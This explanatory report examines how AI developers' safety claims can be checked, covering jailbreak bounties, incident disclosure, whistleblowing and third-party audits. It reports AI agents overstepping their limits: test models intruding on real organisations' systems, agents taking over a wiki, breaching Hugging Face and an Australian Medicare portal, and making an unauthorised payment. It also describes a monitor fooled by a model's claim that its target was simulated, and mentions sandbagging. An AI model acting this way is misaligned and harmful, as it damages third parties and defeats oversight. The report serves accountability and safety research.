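Meta's *Terms & conditions* give researchers fairly broad protection. They authorise testing of products in scope and waive conflicting terms of service for that purpose. Meta promises not to sue researchers who comply or report them to the police, and it excuses accidental violations. If somebody else takes legal action against a researcher who followed the rules, Meta will make it known that it had authorised the work. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but doesn't offer to help against third parties.

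Both companies alone decide whether a researcher has complied, so their promises protect researchers less than a right that a court would enforce. Publicly breaking a promise would still damage a company's standing with the researchers it relies on. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise protects people who test for jailbreaks, since its security policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. An older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules dealt with this gap by offering safe harbour, but no payment, for research on model behaviour. Google instead points to an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

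A company that promises not to sue researchers may still suspend their accounts, which ends the research. To test whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's monitoring software can flag that request as misuse.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and account suspensions (a technical safe harbour). Researchers would still have to follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Independent reviewers would help decide which researchers get protection, to keep companies from choosing their own critics.

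Criminals can call themselves researchers too. If a company stopped suspending accounts whenever someone claimed to be testing its safety, it would soon have no working safeguard, and an independent reviewer could approve the wrong person. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by vetting applicants themselves, which is safer for them but lets the company being tested pick the testers. Independent vetting seems the better compromise, at least for research that doesn't involve weapons, because a company could still block someone approved by mistake if it had to explain why.

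*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addressed the reporting system as well as protection. It proposed a standard form for reports of AI flaws, so that companies could reproduce and sort them more easily, and disclosure programmes that cover much more than security and include a safe harbour. It also proposed shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone affected. One flaw may exist in several companies' models and in hundreds of products built on them, and the finder currently has to contact each company separately.

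Piao and colleagues cite a case in which Boucher and colleagues found that text characters invisible to human readers could change how many commercial language systems behaved. Boucher and colleagues reported the flaw to the companies but received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed it at the time. A shared system could have recorded which companies had received the report and which had answered, though it wouldn't have forced any of them to act.

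Google had already noted in its anniversary post that a broad scope is difficult because a bounty pays the first reporter, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. This is a good objection to paying for every jailbreak but a weaker one to the 2025 proposal, because a company can accept and count reports without paying for each one. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm, and planned grants for selected researchers to study them and work out how to measure their impact and spot duplicates.

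Concerns about cost and secrecy are harder to answer. Someone has to read the reports, and sending a working biological jailbreak to dozens of companies would make a leak much more likely. The shared system would need to send full details only to the developers that could fix the flaw, and a brief warning to everyone else.

### Results of the bounties

The companies publish enough to show that their programmes receive and reward reports, but very little about flaws in model behaviour.

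| Programme and period | Reports | Rewards or repairs | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, generative AI, first year to October 2024 | Over 140 | About one in six led to a repair or other mitigation | Over $50,000 |
| Google, AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Not published | Over $400,000 |
| Meta, all products, 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 rewarded | Over $2.3 million |
| Meta, all products, 2025 | About 13,000 | Almost 800 valid | Over $4 million |
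| OpenAI, security, April 2023 to March 2026 | Not published | 417 rewarded | Not published |
| OpenAI, safety, first few days | Not published | 2 rewarded | About $1,000 |

Google's first-year result is the most informative, because it includes reports, repairs and payments for AI products alone. The success rate of one in six was similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records the Tokyo event, where each report earned about $5,700 on average, compared with roughly $360 in the first year. By October 2025 Google had paid over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, SecurityWeek reported. If the totals count the same things, nearly all of that money went to invited researchers at this one event, even though Google also runs an open AI bounty.

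Meta rewarded about 6 per cent of bug bounty reports in both 2024 and 2025, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) and its figures for the following year (Meta, 2025). Neither total includes a separate number for AI. Many submissions to any large bounty are mistaken, out of scope or duplicates, so the low share doesn't prove that Meta dismisses researchers. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many reports were rejected for each reason, but Meta lists its usual reasons without giving counts.

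For OpenAI's security bounty, only the accepted flaws are public. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported 50 by mid-June 2023, with an average reward of about $786. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported 209 in March 2025, when OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. A year later, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported 417, with an average reward of $590.95 over the previous three months. The top reward had grown fivefold while the average had, if anything, fallen, so the advertised maximum is a poor guide to what researchers earn. The safety bounty's two rewards came too soon after its launch to show much about it.

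Anthropic offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in *Model safety bug bounty* and $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and it now offers $35,000. Both earlier rounds tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, when a flaw could still change the design. Higher rewards may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that Anthropic values them more. Anthropic published the result of a week-long public challenge in February 2025, in which four people passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. But its programme page for the ongoing bounty does not list the number of reports, payments or repairs. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July, it did not disclose whether anyone had won the original one.

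Data on how long fixes take are even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute found that staff on the X and xAI programme usually triaged reports within about a day and resolved them in about three weeks. These figures are from 2025 and cover conventional security flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish no average time to fix an AI flaw on their bounty pages.

In one case, Sandeep Hodkasia found a flaw in Meta's AI chatbot that exposed other people's private prompts and answers. Çıtak (2025), in *Meta paid a $10,000 bounty for a major AI privacy flaw*, reports that Meta fixed it and paid him. Hodkasia told TechCrunch that he reported the flaw on 26 December 2024 and that Meta released the fix on 24 January 2025, under a month later. The process worked in this case, and the public learned of the flaw through press coverage in July because Hodkasia was free to talk about it.

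The Deep Dive's *X Refuses to Pay Bug Bounty On Critical Vulnerability* describes what happened to a researcher who reported a serious flaw in X. By the researcher's account, X replied that it had known about the flaw for a year and would pay nothing. The researcher published it, someone else showed how dangerous it could be, and X repaired it shortly afterwards. X then removed the researcher from its bug bounty programme for breaking HackerOne's code of conduct. The flaw had nothing to do with AI, but xAI now uses the same programme. X had a fair point that publishing an unrepaired flaw exposes users, but by its own account it had left them exposed for a year.

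## What do developers disclose about their own models and incidents?

Bounties reveal little about how models misbehave, so the public relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. Besides the system card that accompanies a new model, a company may publish a risk report, in which it argues how much danger its models pose, given their tests and safeguards. An incident report covers a particular failure, in testing or in public use. The company decides what to leave out of all these documents.

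Anyone with access to a released model can check parts of its system card by running the same public benchmarks and comparing the scores. But companies often test for dangerous abilities on versions without the usual safeguards, which most outsiders can't get, and readers can't tell whether the company left out a test. Risk reports are harder to check, because their conclusions depend on the company's judgement of evidence that is mostly private.

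Many products have no safety document of their own. Researchers who compile the AI Agent Index looked for safety information about 30 leading agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published system cards for only four of the agents by the end of 2025, and no internal safety test results for 25. Leon Staufer, who led the work, argues that developers concentrate on the underlying language model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules. Larkfield, the invented email company, could truthfully tell customers that the model inside its agent has a system card, but that card would not cover what the agent does with a stranger's email.

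### Who reported five incidents

A company may also leave something out because it doesn't know what happened in its own tests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both searched old records and found that their models had acted without permission on other people's systems, sometimes months earlier. The table gives the dates for five cases.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who told the public |
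|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three intrusions during tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth intrusion | January | August | Anthropic, 9 September |
| OpenAI, posts on a German wiki | Spring | Before outsiders published it | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
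| OpenAI, unauthorised cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | OpenAI, mid-October |

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff found three incidents within a day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

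Six days from discovery to publication is fast, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic (2026) published that case on 9 September, after a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside investigation exposed a gap in the internal one before METR had examined anything.

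In its September account, Anthropic also corrected its July explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September it thought that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It had also found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, but when staff reran that test from various points, the model usually carried on.

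The first explanation in an incident report is best treated as provisional, even when the company is candid. The July dates turned out to be right, but the count and the diagnosis did not. Anthropic deserves credit for revising both in public, since few outsiders could have shown that either was wrong.

Outsiders can check one case fairly well, because Anthropic released the transcript of the run that worried it most. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, which it doesn't name. Nobody outside can repeat the search of 481 million transcripts either. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude, to look for misconduct by others in the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some reassurance. However, Anthropic found in a test that a separate monitor would have missed the most serious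 case, because it accepted the misbehaving model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

All four incidents happened during the kind of test Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Its earlier system cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour, but its pre-release checks did not reveal anything this severe. Someone who had read those cards would have known about this kind of fault but badly underestimated its consequences.

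On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further Claude incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats it separately from the other four. When outside testers can publish their findings, the public can learn of an incident without waiting for the developer to disclose it.

### OpenAI's rules and its 19 cases

OpenAI wrote its disclosure rules after outsiders revealed an incident it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.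 Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it.

OpenAI said the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It conceded on X that it was "past time for us to define standards", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

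OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports. Misalignment is the industry's word for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. Any employee can flag a case, and staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a little more investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

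The cases that matter most to outsiders are therefore likely to have no deadline. OpenAI has a decent reason for this, since complicated cases take time and a hasty explanation can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. But it could set a short deadline for warning the affected organisation and publish the full explanation later.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to report. It gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These priorities suit researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of a familiar fault, but they may not suit people whose websites are affected by one. The wiki posts could arguably still go unreported, because OpenAI's reason for staying silent about them was that it had seen similar behaviour before.

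OpenAI described its first six reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about. It also warned that they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). At least three of the six cases were discovered on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so OpenAI had known about them for 114 days when it published the reports.

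*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. However, it disclosed an incident from 6 October within ten days.

Outsiders can read these reports but can't verify much in them. OpenAI rated one of the June cases critical but did not name the government website involved. Press accounts disagree on the date of the oldest case. Forlini puts it in January, but The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025 among the first six reports.

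OpenAI has also published far fewer reports than it has sent private notices. It has published 19, but by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The difference is not a count of undisclosed incidents, because one incident can affect many organisations and some of the notices may concern minor activity. Still, the 19 reports cover only part of what OpenAI thought serious enough to tell somebody about.

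### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 19 June Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public 97 days later. Government papers and the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) make it possible to break down the delay.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after a review of billions of old runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government took the remaining 14 days.

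OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, so the company was now submitting a report to a disclosure programme instead of receiving one. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. This was a poor way to tell a government that a company's own agent had broken into its systems, and Albanese called it unacceptable. The agency's staff were also slow, and the government had failed to detect the breach itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine that failure too.

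The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The disclosure matters more here than the damage because so much of the disclosure is on record. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. In Bovens's terms, this is a forum demanding an account, although from the government rather than OpenAI. The papers contain far less about what OpenAI's staff were doing between 12 August and 10 September.

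### Staff reporting channels

Some employees know what their company has left out of its reports, and a staff reporting channel gives them a way to object.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, contractors and interns write anonymously to the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI's compliance team manages. The company forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report breaches of the state's law on frontier AI.

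OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of safety policy. If someone reports misconduct such as fraud or harassment, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a rule, and the person who reported it should normally get an update within 30 days. If someone reports that a model is unsafe, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern up to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI doesn't regard the process as a formal investigation. This is partly reasonable, because colleagues can honestly disagree about a model's risks without anyone having done wrong. However, a safety concern can end with confirmation that the proper managers considered it, without anybody deciding whether the employee was right.

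The Future of Life Institute judges whistleblowing on whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. An outsider can assess the first two by reading the policy. The third is much harder to assess, because an absence of complaints may mean that there are no problems or that staff are afraid to report them. The institute partly fills this gap with a survey that includes 16 questions on whistleblowing, but companies answer it themselves. In July it gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability, the group of indicators that includes whistleblowing. It had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade could not reflect the dismissals that autumn.

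Staff reporting channels add to published reports only if employees trust them. OpenAI's framework lets anyone flag an incident, but the company decides whether to publish it. An employee who thinks the company was wrong to withhold a case can report it to the Integrity Line and then to an outside authority. This option makes it riskier for a company to leave out something important, even if no employee ever uses it.

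### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

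The researchers published their account on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces several of their posts.

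Three researchers fired by OpenAI argued in a joint letter to its oversight bodies that the dismissals, and what the company had said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company, and feared that it would use the dismissals as a reason to end that work, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

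OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It maintained that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for good-faith mistakes. It also repeated its commitment to bringing in outside assessors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared.

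Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company may have good grounds to dismiss somebody who passes on secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the secrets without revealing them. But OpenAI holds the evidence, investigated the case and made the decision, and by Korbak's account it never told him what he had done wrong. An independent person with access to the file, such as a former judge, could report whether the evidence supported the dismissals without publishing any of it.

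OpenAI's policy leaves the researchers' position unclear. Staff may always turn to government bodies, but METR is a private non-profit, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee whose job is to talk to METR therefore needs to know exactly what the company has authorised. Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own incidents expressly permits employees to share confidential information, which should leave much less room for this kind of dispute.

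Whoever is right, the dismissals probably make the channel less useful. An employee deciding whether to call an evaluator will think about what happened to Korbak and won't know which conversation led to his dismissal.

### Why the more open company can look worse

Suppose Larkfield's agents cause 50 incidents in a year. Larkfield searches thoroughly, finds 40 and publishes 20. A rival's agents cause 200 incidents, but the rival finds 20 and publishes two. Judging by the published numbers, the rival looks ten times safer, though its agents caused four times as many incidents.

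Real companies face a version of this problem. According to the Standard's article, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the longest public lists of incidents. Both are also among the most prominent developers, so disclosure may have had little to do with it. But an executive at a company that discloses less could easily conclude that silence is safer, and the laws that now require some incident reports cover only part of what a company might publish.

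Readers can partly correct for this by asking how hard a company looked. Anthropic's July search found intrusions in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This figure is rough because it covers only runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the search missed some of those. A later search of similar tests could still be compared with it. OpenAI's 19 cases have no such denominator because the company picked them for what they teach, so they can't show whether its models misbehave more often than other companies' models.

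It also matters who found the incident. When a company finds and publishes a case that the affected organisation had missed, as Anthropic did in July, this is evidence that its monitoring works at least some of the time. A case that outsiders find first, such as the wiki posts, counts against the company's monitoring and candour, and more heavily if the company already knew. Companies can also be fairly compared by the delay between discovery and notification, since it doesn't depend on how many incidents there were. The delay was three days for Anthropic's first three cases and at least 29 days for Medicare.

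Comparing one company's incident counts over time can also mislead. Forlini reports that OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic. If OpenAI lists more incidents next year, the increase may be due to better detection.

Disclosing an incident should not excuse it. An intrusion is just as bad for its victim when the company reports it promptly, and readers who give OpenAI credit for publishing 19 cases should still hold those cases against it.

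Companies that have published nothing about incidents are the hardest to judge. The AI Agent Index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of its 30 agents, which doesn't show whether the other 25 had none or had some that went unpublished. A buyer can at least ask the developer whether it has searched its logs for incidents, how many runs the search covered, and whom it would tell if it found one.

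## What counts as a third-party audit?

Companies often respond to doubts about their own reports by bringing in outsiders for what they call external testing, third-party assessment or independent review. The conclusions a reader can draw from this work depend on what the outsiders examined and what they compared it with.

### Six kinds of outside scrutiny

| Kind | What outsiders examine | Criteria | What a reader may conclude |
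|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red-teaming | A model's safeguards | Whether an attack gets through | These attacks work, and others may too |
| Pre-release testing | One or more versions of a model | The tester's own tests | What that version did under those conditions |
| Review of a company's report | The company's evidence and reasoning | The reviewer's judgement | Whether an informed outsider found the argument sound |
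| Assessment of a whole company | Models, their internal use and the controls on them | The assessor's own method | How serious the assessor thought a particular risk was at the time |
| Audit against a safety framework | What the company did | The company's published policy | Whether the company kept its promises |
| Management certificate | Procedures and records | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a process for managing AI |

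Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards on the company's behalf. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that two outside organisations, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, results depend on the attackers' skill. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a team that stopped after five might have reported that the safeguards held.

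Pre-release testers usually study what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams used their own methods to study GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Some teams could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helped them spot sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help them and how much it would help a novice. Those scores are informed opinions, so another panel might have scored the model differently.

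Testers have few agreed standards, and their methods quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that works alone for hours. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators.

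A reviewer checks the company's work without repeating it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model (the numbers that make up a trained model), its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, to estimate what a criminal might do with it. Few outside teams have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. That is a good way to run a review, but reviewers can judge only the evidence the company gives them.

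A company that uses independent reviewers may not use them for every model. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of the safety evaluations of nine flagship models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and found no mention of any. METR had published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the preceding model, Opus 4.6, on 12 March 2026.

The closest thing to an assessment of whole companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It studied only the risk that AI agents inside a company might start running on their own without anyone knowing. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to also cover deliberate misuse by customers,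 theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so a company could do well in METR's assessment and still protect its customers' data badly.

An audit against a safety framework uses written criteria, but the company being audited wrote them. Brundage and colleagues observe that frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and contain vague claims about safeguards, which leaves an auditor little to verify. A company can also change its framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. An auditor who checked them only against the new text might correctly report full compliance. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply the law and the industry's best practice as well.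 Illinois will require yearly audits by outsiders from 2028.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers, for example, who is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects problems. A certification body checks a company's records and practices against the standard, so the certificate does come from an audit in the full sense. However, a certificate would show Larkfield's customers only that the company has a process for dealing with the risks of its email agent, not how many malicious emails get through. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar gap in security, where ordinary certificates and audits are mature and widely used but checks on dangers specific to AI are much less developed.

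So an audit isn't necessarily stronger evidence than other kinds of assessment. An evaluator who spends three weeks trying to get a model to write cyberattacks probably learns more about the model than a certifier who checks paperwork against a standard, even though only the certifier's work counts as an audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can examine the same company and deserve very different amounts of trust, because one may verify what the other accepts on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The level measures how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

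| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost | Feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months. Partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
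| 3, high | Several years. All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous. As level 3, plus inspection of hardware and sites by several separately chosen teams | Very little | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

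Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are rough guesses.

At level 1, an auditor can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. For example, the auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor wouldn't discover a model that the company hadn't disclosed, and might miss an ability that takes skill to bring out.

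The level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions and interviews staff to find out whether they follow the written policy. It also compares the statistical pattern of the audited model's answers with that of the public version to confirm that they are the same model. These checks should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, though a careful, sustained deception could go undetected.

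At level 3 the auditor may examine anything in the company, and someone other than the company pays. The auditor also tracks the company's use of computing power, because a large secret training run would leave a gap in the accounts. Level 4, for people who expect the company to cheat, adds surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering and rewards for staff who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need it.

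The higher levels are worth the money because an auditor's findings can be correct for the system it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks on Larkfield's main email agent and finds that the filters work. Larkfield also runs an older agent without filters for one large client, which the auditor never sees. A month later, Larkfield gives the main agent access to customers' calendars, and the audit no longer describes the product.

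Brundage and colleagues call the first error portfolio blindness and the second configuration drift. They add two more. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company with a well-defended public product may leave the model's weights exposed to theft. Their levels are for developers of the most capable models, and Larkfield only builds on one, but those developers make the same kinds of change. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had altered Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention the changes. Google called them very minor, and they may well have been, but a reader of the card would not have known about them.

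Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. They judge that best practice in January 2026 was at that level, and want leading companies to move to level 2 soon. They don't consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet, largely because the auditor would have to know that nothing was missing. Someone could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the auditor might never find out.

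Their use of "audit" for level 1 is generous, and they admit that such work would not qualify under some other fields' standards. They also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not exist yet, but they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. A cautious reader could treat level 1 as a review with unusually good access. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in companies adopting the scheme. This doesn't make the distinctions less useful.

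METR's 2026 pilot probably falls between levels 1 and 2. It looked at how companies use their models internally, which a level 1 auditor mostly leaves out. But it covered only one type of risk over one month, from 16 February to 16 March, whereas a level 2 audit takes months and covers company practices more broadly. METR has since run a second exercise, from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

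### Evidence that an audit is real

Someone who hears that an outsider has audited a company can ask seven questions:

1. Who did the work? An unnamed auditor has no reputation to lose. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them, though it named three when the Future of Life Institute asked.
2. What did the auditor cover, and what did it leave out? The report should give a reason for each omission, because running out of time is very different from meeting a refusal.
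3. When did the work take place, and on which version of the model? Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
4. What could the auditor see, and what did it ask for and not get? Financial auditors can hold an unjustified refusal against a company, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.
5. Who paid, and do the auditor and company have other ties, such as shares or consulting work?
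6. Who could edit the findings or stop their publication?
7. Where is the full report? If the company has to remove secrets, the auditor should confirm that the public version is still fair.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations formed in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. Testers who follow it disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publishing and possible conflicts of interest.

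METR's pilot does well on most of these questions. METR named the four companies, gave the dates and published a long report under its own name. It also stated that, except where the report says so, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. That statement is valuable because METR knew what had been removed. The answers on money and on the full findings are less complete. METR discloses that companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which cost a company less than a fee but are still useful to METR. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), mentions that METR also prepared a private report for each company, so the public has only part of what METR wrote.

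The auditor's access and its control over publication matter most. A well-known firm can put its name on a report, give the dates of the audit and disclose its fee, but the public learns almost nothing if the firm saw very little or needed the company's permission to publish unfavourable findings.

### Pre-release testing at four companies

The Future of Life Institute used public documents and survey answers from four companies, up to 3 June 2026, to compile the terms on which outsiders tested those companies' leading models.

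| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | UK AI Security Institute | Eight firms, including Apollo Research and Scale AI |
| Longest access | Between two and three weeks | Between two and three weeks | Not specified | Not specified |
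| Deepest access | A version that refuses nothing | Safety filters off | Unreleased version with its full chain of thought | A version that refuses nothing |
| Pay | Offered to all, though some decline | Paid for testers' time | Not specified | Not specified |
| Publication | Needs OpenAI's approval | Google publishes its own summary | After review by Anthropic | Not specified |
| Finished before wide internal use? | No | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

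Of the other five companies in the index, Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's documents didn't specify whether it had used outside testers.

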